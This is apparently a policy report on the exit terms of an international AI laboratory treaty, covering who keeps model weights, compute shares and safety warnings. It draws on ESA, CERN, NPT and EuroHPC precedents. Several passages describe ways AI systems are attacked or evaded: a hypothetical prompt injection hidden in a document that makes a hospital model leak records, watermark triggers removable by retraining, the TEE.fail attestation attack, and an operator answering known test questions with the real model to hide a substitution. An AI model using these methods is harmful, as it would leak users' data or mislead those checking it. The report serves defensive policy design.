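Some terms for leaving must be settled before any member leaves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a US-led partnership, would have the United States and allies such as Britain, Japan and Canada commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips. If one of them left after the chips were ordered but before they were delivered, the others would need to know at once who owed its share.

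The founders could agree on a short provisional clause covering notice, debts on signed contracts, a fixed period of continued hosted access, and arbitration that stays open to former members. ESA's exit article covers notice and debts in a few paragraphs. The founders could wait to set the price of a departing member's share until the laboratory had a model to value.

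## Model weights when a member leaves

The EU can end a country's use of Galileo's secure signal by withholding new keys. A laboratory could cut off hosted access to a model just as easily, but it could not recall weights that a member already holds. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive, and a copy works as well as the original.

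The founders therefore need an exit rule before they distribute any model weights. They could let a departing member keep the models finished before its exit, give it hosted access only, require it to delete its copies under inspection, or take away both its copies and its access.

### Keeping a copy

The simplest rule is to let a departing member keep its models. Nobody has to search its computers, and its ministries can keep using the systems they have built. The treaty would need a list of finished models, a delivery date and a license that survives withdrawal. The license would have to specify whether the former member may sell access, share the weights with allies or use them to train new models.

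Delivery would also depend on the law of the country where the weights are stored. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to get a license before any export, reexport or transfer of its Fable and Mythos models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented because it applied export controls both to AI models and to providing access to them. If a laboratory's host state issued a similar order after a member gave notice, the member could be unable to get the copy it was owed under the treaty. To prevent this, the host could grant a standing export license when the laboratory is founded.

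The other members would struggle to enforce the license abroad. They could train each member's copy to give a distinctive answer to a secret prompt, so that investigators could trace a leaked model to its source. But a former member could remove that answer with further training, and nobody outside would see how it used the model in its own data centers. The former member would also have to protect the file for years after the laboratory's security rules stopped applying to it. A thief needs only the least secure copy, so every departure under this rule would raise the risk of theft by adding a site that the remaining members could not inspect.

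### Hosted access only

If the laboratory runs every model itself, a departing member has no copy to give back. The treaty would have to specify which models the former member may use, for how long, at what price and with how much computing capacity. The laboratory could easily monitor this use because every request would pass through its own machines.

A former member would find it harder to check that it was getting what it was promised. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a country supplying AI could copy sensitive data that foreign users send to its models, and a former member would face the same risk. The operator could also secretly substitute a weaker model. The former member could put the same questions to the model before and after its exit and compare the answers, but an operator that recognized the questions could use the original model for those and the weaker one for everything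 else.

The American order of June 2026 showed how quickly hosted access can end. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no way to comply except by disabling both models for everyone, which it did late on a Friday. Fable 5 had been available for three days. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

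Eighteen days is a short interruption, but a hospital that depended on one of these models would have had no time to prepare. Anthropic had no dispute with the customers it cut off, so a promise from the laboratory alone would not protect a former member. The host state would also have to promise not to interrupt the service, and a second member state could keep a copy ready to run. The host might still break its promise in a security crisis, and the former member would then have to rely on whatever arbitration the treaty provided.

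### Deletion under inspection

A laboratory could instead give members copies of the weights and require them to delete these when they leave. It would need to keep a register, starting with the first delivery, that lists every copy and backup, the machines that hold them and the people with access, so that inspectors would know where to look.

Inspectors can check fairly reliably whether a machine they know about still holds the weights. They fill its entire storage with random data and then have the machine return that data. If it has no hidden storage, it can return everything only by overwriting whatever it held before. The test cannot detect copies kept elsewhere, such as on a drive that somebody took home a year earlier.

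A hidden copy is easier to store than to use at scale. Serving a powerful model to a whole government takes many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors with access to data centers might notice. An intelligence agency running the same model for a few dozen analysts would need far less equipment and could probably escape detection. A deletion requirement can therefore keep a former member from using the model openly across its economy, but it offers little protection against secret use.

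The rule would work better if the departing member had something to lose by cheating. The treaty could offer several years of hosted access in return for deletion, and let the laboratory end that access if it found a hidden copy.

### Losing everything

Under the harshest rule, a departing member gives up its copies of the weights, its hosted access and any models it derived from the laboratory's. If the laboratory has never distributed weights, it can easily enforce this rule by closing the member's accounts.

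If members do hold copies, the rule encourages the behavior it is meant to prevent, because a government that expects to lose all access has a reason to make a secret copy before it gives notice and no reason to admit to it afterward. It would also be reluctant to use the laboratory's models in public services while still a member. Total loss of access makes more sense as a penalty for a member expelled for misusing a model, and even then the treaty could give hospitals and other essential users a few months to switch.

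### The nuclear right of return

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets most of its members receive civilian nuclear technology if they accept safeguards (inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) and do not build nuclear weapons. A state may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. It could therefore import what it needs as a member and then withdraw to build a weapon.

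North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Spain's departure from CERN also followed a suspended notice, but at most a year's dues were at stake there. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2009 the UN Security Council demanded, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*, that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the treaty and to safeguards, but it has not done so.

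Later in 2009 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1887, which deals with withdrawal more generally. The full text is in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress* (2009). Three of its paragraphs would be useful to the designers of an AI laboratory:

- A state that leaves the NPT remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.
- Suppliers should reserve a right to demand the return of nuclear material and equipment if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement or the IAEA finds that it has broken it. This right should extend to any plutonium or enriched uranium made with the supplied goods.
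- Suppliers should require safeguards to continue on those goods, and on material made with them, after the buyer's agreement ends.

The Council only "encourages" suppliers to demand a right of return and "urges" them to require continuing safeguards, so each applies only if a supplier puts it in the contract. These terms might not have stopped North Korea, because it made its plutonium in a reactor it had built itself. The founders of a laboratory could do better by writing both obligations into their treaty, which would bind every member from the start.

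A right of return suits equipment such as a reactor because the buyer no longer has it once the supplier takes it back. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and compare the result with the records. A state that returns a disk of model weights may still have a copy on another disk, and weighing would not reveal it.

The right of return does not cover knowledge even in the nuclear case. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit* describes the right as covering material made with imported "technology", but the resolution mentions only material and equipment. A supplier can take back a centrifuge but not an engineer's knowledge of how to build one, and model weights are more like that knowledge than like the centrifuge.

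Continuing safeguards suit weights better, since they do not depend on getting anything back. A former member could keep a model but accept inspections of the data centers that run it, along with a ban on certain uses. The rule on plutonium is also worth borrowing, so that a treaty covers new models trained on the original's answers as well as the original file. This training method, called distillation, produces a model that contains none of the original weights but can have much of the original's ability.

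### Tying weights to particular chips

A laboratory could regain some control over distributed copies by encrypting them. Some AI chips and processors have a secure mode in which they can send a signed statement identifying their hardware and software. The laboratory would release the key only to machines whose statements showed approved hardware and software, and the decrypted weights would stay in protected memory. If the keys expired every week, access to the weights would depend on renewal, much as access to the PRS does, and a departing member's copy would stop working within a week of its last renewal.

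This method is vulnerable because the member has the machines. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They used less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a processor and its memory and extract the secret keys that sign such statements. They could then forge the statements and also get around the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which would stop most criminals but not a government that owns the data center.

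Abecassis and colleagues similarly advise a joint partnership to minimize its use of computers in non-member states, partly because foreign providers could interfere with its models. They add that this advice might change if better hardware security made physical access much harder to exploit. Until then, a laboratory should assume that a determined member could extract the weights from any machine in that member's possession.

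Hardware locks would also give a former member less independence than they appear to. The member would keep its queries to the model private, but the laboratory could still shut the model down by refusing to supply a key. A locked copy is therefore closer to hosted access than to ownership, and the founders should not count it as a full copy when they negotiate.

Companies already guard their most capable models closely. Abecassis and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. Such protections are mainly meant to keep thieves out, and they do less against a departing member, whose staff may have had authorized access for years.

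Forethought's draft treaty would split the key to the weights among the founders, and the gap it leaves is easier to close. When a founder left, the others could re-encrypt the weights under a new key, divide that key among themselves and destroy their pieces of the old one. The departing founder's piece would then be useless if the others had in fact destroyed their old pieces.

### What an acquired-rights clause would cover

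If the laboratory's treaty copied ESA's clause on acquired rights, the clause would fairly clearly cover a finished model that the departing member already held under a permanent license. Fine-tuned versions, models still in training and later security fixes would cause disputes.

**Fine-tuned versions.** Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller body of data. For example, a health ministry might fine-tune the laboratory's model on patient records. The result combines the work of both, and ESA's clause does not settle who may keep it. The ESA Convention, in the United Nations treaty series, lets a member withhold information it obtained outside the agency if sharing it would harm the member's security. A similar rule would let the ministry refuse to hand over its version, but would not necessarily let it keep using the laboratory's part.

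Whether the ministry can keep its work may depend on how it stored that work. Some fine-tuning methods change the whole model, and nobody can then separate the ministry's contribution from the original. Others put the changes in a small add-on file that does nothing without the original model. The ministry could keep that file even if it had to delete everything else, and use it again if it regained access.

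If the laboratory adopted ESA's rules, a departing member could have to pay for a model that was still in training when it left, and that it would probably have no right to use. A member that gives notice in March 2027 owes its share of every contract signed by the end of that year. If the laboratory signed a contract in November 2027 for a training run ending in February 2029, the member would have to pay its full share of the cost, even though the model would be finished two months after its exit.

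The member might instead claim one of the unfinished copies of the model that developers save during training. The laboratory could reply that it had never released that copy to anyone. It would also have a good safety argument, since developers usually wait until near the end of training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and an unfinished copy might lack that training. Under a fairer rule, a departing member would either pay its share and receive the finished model or owe nothing more for it.

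ESA's clause gives a member that leaves no claim to improvements made after its exit, but a model without later security fixes can become more dangerous to use over time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable Chinese model, studied published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. It worked out the flaws behind them and built successful attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each.

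If the laboratory fixed the software that runs its models, an attacker who obtained the fix could use it to attack a former member that never received it. The treaty could require the laboratory to supply such fixes for two or three years. The laboratory would give up little by doing so, because fixing the software does not make the model more capable. Flaws in the model itself are harder to deal with. Developers often correct them by retraining, so the laboratory might have to give the former member a better model to fix the old one.

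### What a frozen copy is worth

ESA's notice period is long compared with the pace of AI progress. If a member gave notice on 1 March 2027, its withdrawal would take effect 22 months later, on 31 December 2028. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one general scale. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise by about 26 points over the notice period, which gives a rough idea of how far AI might advance in that time.

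That rate may already be too low. Epoch AI calculated it from models released up to June 2026, and its trend line predicted a best score of about 168 for early November. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues. That is about five months ahead of the trend, although they caution that it is a single data point. The record was 153 in November 2025, so it rose 21 points in a year. If that pace continued, the record would rise about 39 points during the notice period.

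A gap of 26 points is large, about the difference between Claude Fable 5.2 and o3-pro, which had the top score in June 2025. A government could still use a model that far behind to translate documents or sort letters, but relying on one to defend its networks would put it at a serious disadvantage.

A leaver's copy should also be compared with the open-weight models anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a wider gap of six to seven months for hacking and cyber defense.

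If these gaps stayed the same and the laboratory's models were as good as the best in the world, a copy would lose its advantage on roughly this schedule:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The member gives notice |
| June 2027 | Free models match the best model from the day of the notice |
| 31 December 2028 | The member leaves |
| April 2029 | Free models match the best model from the day of the exit |
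| July 2029 | Free models match that model's cyber abilities too |

A copy frozen at the date of notice would therefore have been behind free models for about a year and a half when the member left. Even a copy of the newest model on the exit date would put the member only three to seven months ahead. A joint laboratory would probably be somewhat behind the leading companies, which would shorten or remove that lead.

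The price of a given level of AI performance is also falling, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that it is falling faster than it has for any other transformative technology. A former member could soon buy access to an equally capable model cheaply from someone else. The main value of keeping a copy of the old model would be that no foreign government could switch it off, and a downloaded open model offers most of that independence too.

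This comparison depends on companies continuing to release strong models openly. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to push to end such releases once the models become dangerous enough. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If a later government imposed one, a copy of the laboratory's last model could stay valuable for years, and the remaining members would have a stronger reason to keep it from the departing member.

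### New models during the notice period

In 22 months the laboratory might finish several models, and the members would have to decide whether the departing state should receive them. It would have a good claim under ESA's approach, because it would still be a paying member. The other members could point to Galileo, where the EU shut Britain out of security plans before Britain had left. They would also worry that a state might give notice, collect every new model for almost two years and then leave to compete with them.

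Under Intelsat's rules, a departing member took on no new obligations after giving notice, which suggests a compromise for an AI laboratory. The laboratory could stop handing over weights on the day of the notice and release the member from paying for training runs that had not yet begun. Until it left, the member would keep hosted access to new models as long as it paid its share of the cost of running them. This would avoid disrupting the member's public services while preventing it from leaving with the newest weights.

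The treaty could also let the leaver have a copy of any model once an independent tester found that a freely available one was equally capable, including in dangerous areas such as hacking. At the current pace, the leaver would usually wait less than a year. The other members would give up little, because by then anyone could download a model just as powerful.

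## Computing capacity when a member leaves

A former member that keeps a copy of a model still needs chips to run it. It may have chips and data centers on its own territory, money invested in shared machines elsewhere, or allotted time on machines that the laboratory runs. Many members would have all three.

A member that lends chips to the laboratory can take them back when it leaves, so the laboratory would need enough warning to finish any training run that uses them. Chips the laboratory owns remain its property, although it may struggle to get access to them if they are in a country that has left. A departing member loses the money it has spent on shared machines unless the treaty provides for a refund. It normally also loses its machine time, unless a separate contract guarantees access after it leaves.

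The EU already shares supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). A Joint Undertaking is also the legal form that Petropoulos and colleagues prefer for their AI laboratory. The partnership includes 35 countries, according to a British government press release, *UK joins European super-computing scheme* (2024).

EuroHPC owns LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, and a consortium of eleven countries hosts it, according to LUMI's announcement that the Netherlands had joined. LUMI's *Resource allocation* explains that EuroHPC gets half of the machine time and the consortium countries divide the other half in proportion to what each paid. Sweden contributed about 3.5 percent of the funding and has a corresponding share of the system, according to NAISS, the Swedish supercomputing body. Because EuroHPC owns the machine, Sweden's share entitles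 it to computing time but not to any of the chips.

### What EuroHPC's rules give a state that leaves

EuroHPC's founding regulation of 2021, published on EUR-Lex, lets any member leave on six months' notice. A member that leaves is still bound by obligations EuroHPC took on before the notice. It has no evident claim to a refund, because EuroHPC may not pay surplus revenue to members while it operates. If EuroHPC closes, only the states that are members at that time share what is left, as at CERN and ESA.

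Switzerland's experience suggests that a country can keep computing time after it loses membership. *Digital Europe Programme now open to Switzerland* (Bamert, 2025) reports that Switzerland belonged to EuroHPC in 2019 and 2020 and helped to procure LUMI, which came into operation in 2022. Under a 2021 regulation, Switzerland could be a member only while it was associated with one of the EU programs that fund EuroHPC, and for several years it was not. Yet the Swiss national supercomputing center was still inviting researchers to apply for time on the "Swiss share" of LUMI (CSCS, 2024). They could ask for about a million hours of chip time, starting in April 2025.

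Switzerland lost its status under EU rules, as Britain did with Galileo, but it could still use the share of LUMI it had paid for. This was probably because it held that share through the consortium that hosts LUMI, not through its membership of EuroHPC.

The 2021 regulation also lets some former members keep a vote on decisions about machines they helped pay for. This appears to cover Switzerland, but it applies only to machines that EuroHPC acquired under its 2018 rules. A country that helps pay for a newer machine and then leaves has no such guarantee.

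Norway is contributing €20.4 million for just over 3 percent of LUMI-AI, a new supercomputer at the same Finnish site, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). That share will give Norway more computing power than the whole of Olivia, its most powerful national machine. Norway could not have hosted LUMI-AI itself, because EuroHPC's machines must be located in an EU member state.

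### An illustrative cluster

Suppose, for illustration, that a member paid €2 billion toward a €10 billion cluster in another country and leaves halfway through the cluster's four-year life. If the cluster loses a quarter of its original value each year, it is worth €5 billion when the member leaves, and the member's 20 percent share is worth €1 billion.

Suppose also that the laboratory ordered another €1 billion of chips before the member gave notice, and will pay for them after the member has left. Dismantling the cluster will eventually cost €100 million.

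| Rules like those of | The leaver still pays | The leaver gets back |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| ESA | €200 million for the new chips | Nothing |
| Intelsat | €200 million for the new chips | €1.2 billion, perhaps in installments |
| ITER | €20 million for dismantling, plus €200 million if the new chips count as construction | Nothing |
| EuroHPC | Probably €200 million for the new chips | Nothing, unless a separate contract preserves its machine time |

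Only Intelsat's rules return the €1 billion that the member has paid for the last two years of the cluster's life.

The notice rules matter almost as much as the money. Under CERN's or ESA's rules, a member leaving at the two-year mark would have to give notice during the cluster's first year. ITER's ten-year ban on giving notice would last longer than two generations of chips.

Intelsat's formula relies on accounting value, which can be a poor guide to what old chips are worth. Sigma2 reports that LUMI-AI should have ten times the AI capacity of LUMI when it starts operating in the second half of 2027, about five years after its predecessor. Some of that gain presumably comes from higher spending. Suppose that a euro buys 40 percent more computing each year. After two years, a new cluster as powerful as the old one would cost €5.1 billion and would have four years of use ahead of it. The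 old cluster has two years left, so it is worth about half as much, or €2.55 billion, and the member's share is worth about €510 million.

The laboratory would then overpay the leaver by almost half a billion euros if it used the accounting value. In a chip shortage, used chips might sell for more than their accounting value, and the leaver would lose out instead. The founders should therefore agree on a method of valuation before they buy anything. Before EuroHPC starts to buy a machine that it will own, it must likewise sign an agreement with the host that covers how to calculate the machine's remaining value.

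A laboratory could avoid most of the problem by giving a departing member machine time instead of money. The EU adopted a similar rule in January 2026, in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, for its planned AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centers for training and running AI models. The regulation allows EuroHPC to own, for at least five years, a share of each center's computing equipment that matches the EU's contribution. If the mostly private consortium that runs the center then takes over that share, the EU receives its remaining value as machine time.

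In the example, the departing member would keep 20 percent of the cluster's time for two more years. That is what it originally paid for, so nobody would have to estimate a resale price. It would continue to pay 20 percent of the running costs. The other members might reasonably object if the departing member used the time to train a rival model, so the treaty could restrict it to running existing models or let the laboratory pay it cash instead.

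### When the host state leaves

A departing host can stop the work without touching a chip, because the machine is on its soil and it controls the power, the water and the border. A cluster that loses its cooling has to shut down quickly, and cooling can depend on a lot of equipment. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a shared supercomputer for its member states, and its cooling system includes nine mechanical chillers, four dry coolers and two independent sets of geothermal wells (Treiber, 2024, *ECMWF Site Update*).

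The other members would have some leverage, but less than they might expect:

- They could withhold the keys to the model weights. The host would lose the joint model but could run an openly released one on the same chips.
- They could stop supplying software updates. The machine would keep working, with security flaws that nobody fixed.
- They could refuse to send spare parts. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, the host would still have about 90 percent of them after two years, when the cluster was near the end of its life anyway.
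- They could lock the chips remotely, if the manufacturer had built them to need a regularly renewed digital license. This would work fastest, but few states would want to host a machine that their partners could switch off in an ordinary quarrel.

A hostile exit would therefore hurt both sides. The host would be left with a powerful but aging machine and no access to the model it was built for, while the other members would have the model but too few chips to run it.

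Compensation, ESA's remedy, would suit a ground station better than an AI cluster. In the example, a host that kept the whole cluster would owe €5 billion at accounting value. It apparently could not deduct the €1 billion that its own contributions had bought, because the laboratory, not its members, would own the cluster. ESA's convention has no method for valuing the loss, so the two sides would probably disagree over the amount. The cluster would lose another €208 million in accounting value each month they argued, and the chips would be worn out by the end of a two-year arbitration.

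Money would not replace the missing capacity immediately either. Sigma2 announced the contract for LUMI-AI on 1 September 2026, and the machine should start operating ten to sixteen months later. ESA's notice period of 12 to 24 months would give the laboratory just enough time to build a replacement if it ordered one immediately and the host kept the old cluster running in the meantime.

ESA's alternative, a special agreement on continued use, would keep the machine running, but it could expose the laboratory's secrets because the site would be in a non-member state once the host left. Abecassis and colleagues advise against such an arrangement, and the EU avoided it by moving Galileo's back-up monitoring center. The laboratory could reduce the risk by removing its most sensitive models from the site and using the machine for less secret work.

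Legal protection would help up to a point. ECMWF is immune from its members' courts and from any seizure they order, so that no state's laws take precedence over the others'. A laboratory's treaty could grant the same immunity and state that it continues after a host leaves. If the host seized the machine anyway, the laboratory would have a stronger claim for damages but would still be without the machine.

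### Moving the chips, or selling them to the host

The laboratory might prefer to ship its chips to another member. It would have to find a site with enough power, stop the cluster, and pack and reinstall it, which would use up part of the chips' short working life. It might also need permission from several governments. Under the EU's gigafactory rules, for example, a public oversight body must approve any move of critical assets out of the EU.

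Export controls can also apply to a chip after its first sale. American rules can require a new license to send advanced chips to another country or to transfer them to a different user within the same country. A license may therefore tie the chips to a named owner or place. If the host bought the cluster from the laboratory under an exit agreement, the American government might have to approve the buyer. That requirement would give the United States a say in the settlement even if it did not belong to the laboratory.

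The founders could reduce this risk by asking for licenses that name a second site and allow a sale to the host. Some risk would remain, since a government can usually change or revoke a license.

Once at least five years have passed since a high-end supercomputer passed its acceptance test, EuroHPC may transfer it to the host organization that runs it in return for its remaining value, sell it elsewhere or scrap it. This rule would not cover a host that left in the second year, and the hosting rules do not say what happens to a machine if its host country leaves the EU. EuroHPC's agreements with hosts give the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes, but its judgments would be harder to enforce in a country that had left.

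Because AI chips have a short life, an AI laboratory has an option that ITER's founders, who barred their host from leaving, did not have. It could let a host give notice at any time but require it to keep the existing chips running, at an agreed price, until they wore out. The laboratory would install no new chips there after that, so the host's obligation would end within about four years. During that time, the laboratory could build up its capacity elsewhere.

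The founders can also limit how much depends on any one host. A country selected to host one of EuroHPC's larger machines must wait at least five years before it can compete to host another, which spreads the machines across countries. But dividing computing capacity among too many sites would make it harder to train the largest models. The gigafactory rules allow one center to have sites in several countries, but at least one of those sites must be large enough to count as a gigafactory on its own.

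### Machine time for public services

A research team can postpone an experiment when it loses machine time, but a hospital or weather service may not be able to wait. Treiber reports that ECMWF allots a quarter of its computing resources to its member states. Members run around 15 time-critical forecasting systems at ECMWF, whose results are of little use if they arrive late. ECMWF reserves another quarter for its own time-critical work, including four forecast runs a day.

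A whole government could come to depend on a joint AI model in the same way. If a country's tax office and hospitals used the laboratory's model every day, the country would need both permission to use the model and enough computing time to run it. If a treaty preserved only the permission, the country could be left waiting behind other users.

EuroHPC's rules provide for emergencies but don't guarantee a former member any access. The EU can demand immediate access to the machines for health, climate or other crises, and for its own security. EuroHPC's board can also give time to users in any outside country if this suits the EU's interests, but a departing state would have to ask for it as a favor. ECMWF's history offers little guidance either, because its council ended Yugoslavia's membership by resolution in 2001, years after the country had broken up.

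The laboratory could afford to be generous here, because running existing services would probably take much less computing than training new models. Suppose the departing member's public services use 2 percent of the €10 billion cluster, a tenth of the member's former share. The cluster loses €2.5 billion of value a year, so 2 percent of it costs €50 million a year, plus electricity and maintenance. If the laboratory provided the full amount for one year and half of it for a second, the chips would cost €75 million. The laboratory could deduct this from the €1 billion it would owe the member under Intelsat's rules, or bill the member under the other rules.

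A two-year transition would be reasonable. A state that wanted its own machine would have to run a tender and then wait a year or more for delivery, if LUMI-AI's schedule is typical. A state renting computing from a company could manage with less time, but it would still have to test each service on a different model. The smaller allotment in the second year would encourage ministries to move before the deadline.

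The other members would want to limit this time to services that were already running when the state gave notice, and to forbid training. The former member would want a guaranteed response time and priority over research, so that a large training run could not slow the services its hospitals use. It would also need a way to check that it was getting its share. EuroHPC already requires the organizations that run its machines to submit an audited report each January on who used them, and a laboratory could send a similar report to its former members. If the former member was also the host, the laboratory would depend on its electricity while its ministries depended on the laboratory's model.

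## Safety data when a member leaves

A former member with its own copy of a model and its own chips would still depend on the laboratory for information about the model's faults. The laboratory would keep testing its models after the member left and would hear about incidents in every country that uses them. The former member would also notice faults in daily use that the laboratory's testers had missed.

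The treaty should base what safety data a former member receives and has to report on what would happen if the information got out. A published test method helps anyone who runs a model, while a published attack mostly helps attackers, so the treaty should treat them differently.

### Methods, warnings and attacks

**General methods and results** include ways of testing for dangerous abilities, training techniques that make a model refuse harmful requests, and broad findings about how models fail. Membership hardly matters for these, because the laboratory can publish them. Even competitors publish such results. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety problems and both posted the results on their blogs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The laboratory should keep the exact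 test questions private, since a developer could train a model to pass them.

**Warnings about a particular model** tell its users what can go wrong and what to do about it. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published such a result about two OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

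The institute tested the models with their safeguards against hacking disabled, so ordinary users would not get the same performance. The result is useful to network defenders, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience. An attacker learns little from it beyond the value of bypassing the safeguards.

**Findings that would help an attacker** include working methods for defeating a model's safeguards and flaws that a model has found in other systems. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

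The same kind of finding can belong in different classes at different times. In July 2026 Anthropic openly described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. It could do so because neither affected any system in use (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). A laboratory would therefore have to review its secret findings regularly and publish those that had become harmless, for instance because every user had installed a fix.

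| Class | What a former member should receive | What it should supply |
|---|---|---|
| General methods and results | Whatever the laboratory publishes | Nothing compulsory |
| Warnings about a particular model | Prompt notice, for as long as it runs that model | Prompt notice of flaws and serious incidents |
| Findings that would help an attacker | The precautions, and the details only if it needs them to protect itself | A private report to the laboratory, with no publication before a fix is ready |

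### Who heard about the cryptographic weaknesses

Governments' access to the cryptographic findings depended on their intelligence ties. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms.

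Several EU governments seem to have known less. Ayna.az's *Avropa yeni kibertəhlükəsizlik təhdidlərindən qorxur* (2026) cites a Politico report that they worried about not getting full information from the United States. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected the important details to arrive late. A state that left an AI laboratory on good terms with its former partners might similarly get warnings through its intelligence services. A treaty duty to share warnings would matter most to a state without such good relations.

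The public warning shows that a government can share a fix without revealing the flaw. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In its guidance, the NSA lists encryption methods to remove and a stopgap for older systems, but does not say that anyone has broken the listed methods (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*).

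Because of this discretion, an outside government had to judge the urgency and choose among several timetables without knowing what the companies had found. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and American agencies have until 2035 to finish.

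A host state can also influence what a laboratory discloses. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely on what to reveal and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". A joint laboratory could sincerely promise to warn its former members, but its host might later object.

### A flaw found six months after exit

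Suppose a state leaves the laboratory on 31 December 2028 and lawfully keeps a finished model, which its hospitals use to summarize patient records. In late June 2029 the laboratory's testers find that a short passage hidden in an uploaded document can make the model send confidential records to an outside address. The laboratory warns its current members that day and sends them a filter that blocks such documents a week later.

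If the laboratory had copied CERN's convention, which requires CERN to make its results public, the former member would probably learn of the flaw eventually. But the convention sets no deadline for publication, and attackers would learn of the flaw at the same time as the hospitals.

CERN's clause on exchanging information would not help the former member either. It places the duty on member states, not on CERN, and lets any member state withhold information "in its possession" if it believes sharing it would harm its security. If a remaining member's testing institute had found the flaw, that member could keep it from everyone, including the laboratory.

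ESA's convention requires both the agency and its members to facilitate the exchange of information. Its security exception is narrower than CERN's. A member could rely on the exception if its own institute found the flaw, but not if it heard about the flaw from the laboratory.

Neither point helps a state that has left, because ESA has no duty to tell a former member about faults found after its exit. The laboratory might also need authorization under ESA's transfer rules to send the filter to a non-member.

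The former member's hospitals might instead discover the flaw first. CERN's rules would not require them to report it. ESA's exit article lets the agency and a departing state agree on additional obligations "to be borne by the said State", which could include reporting flaws. The article does not provide for new obligations on the agency. A laboratory that copied it could use it to secure reports from a former member, but would have to arrange separately for any warnings to that member.

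A former member that received no warning would also struggle to find a court to hear its case. CERN's convention refers disputes between member states to the International Court of Justice but does not mention disputes with CERN itself or with former members. ESA's arbitration clause has a similar gap for former members.

Outside these treaties, the former member could cite the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines. The comparison is weak because the mines lay in Albania's own waters, whereas the faulty model would be running in the former member's data centers.

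### Nuclear accidents, aircraft and AI institutes

Governments have accepted stronger duties to warn in nuclear safety. In 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, they adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident could send radioactive material across a border, the country responsible must immediately notify the states that may be physically affected, even if they are not parties to the convention. A state that had left would therefore still be owed a warning. Once its withdrawal took effect, though, the convention would no longer require it to warn others.

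The standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, require member states to share safety information with one another. The country responsible for an aircraft's design must send essential safety information to the countries where the aircraft is registered, and those countries must ensure that reports of faults reach the organization responsible for the design. A state that left the aviation treaty would lose its formal place in this exchange. It would probably still see the most important warnings, because the main regulators publish their mandatory safety notices.

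The developer of an AI model, like the manufacturer of an aircraft, knows the most about how it works, while users see how it fails, so each needs information from the other.

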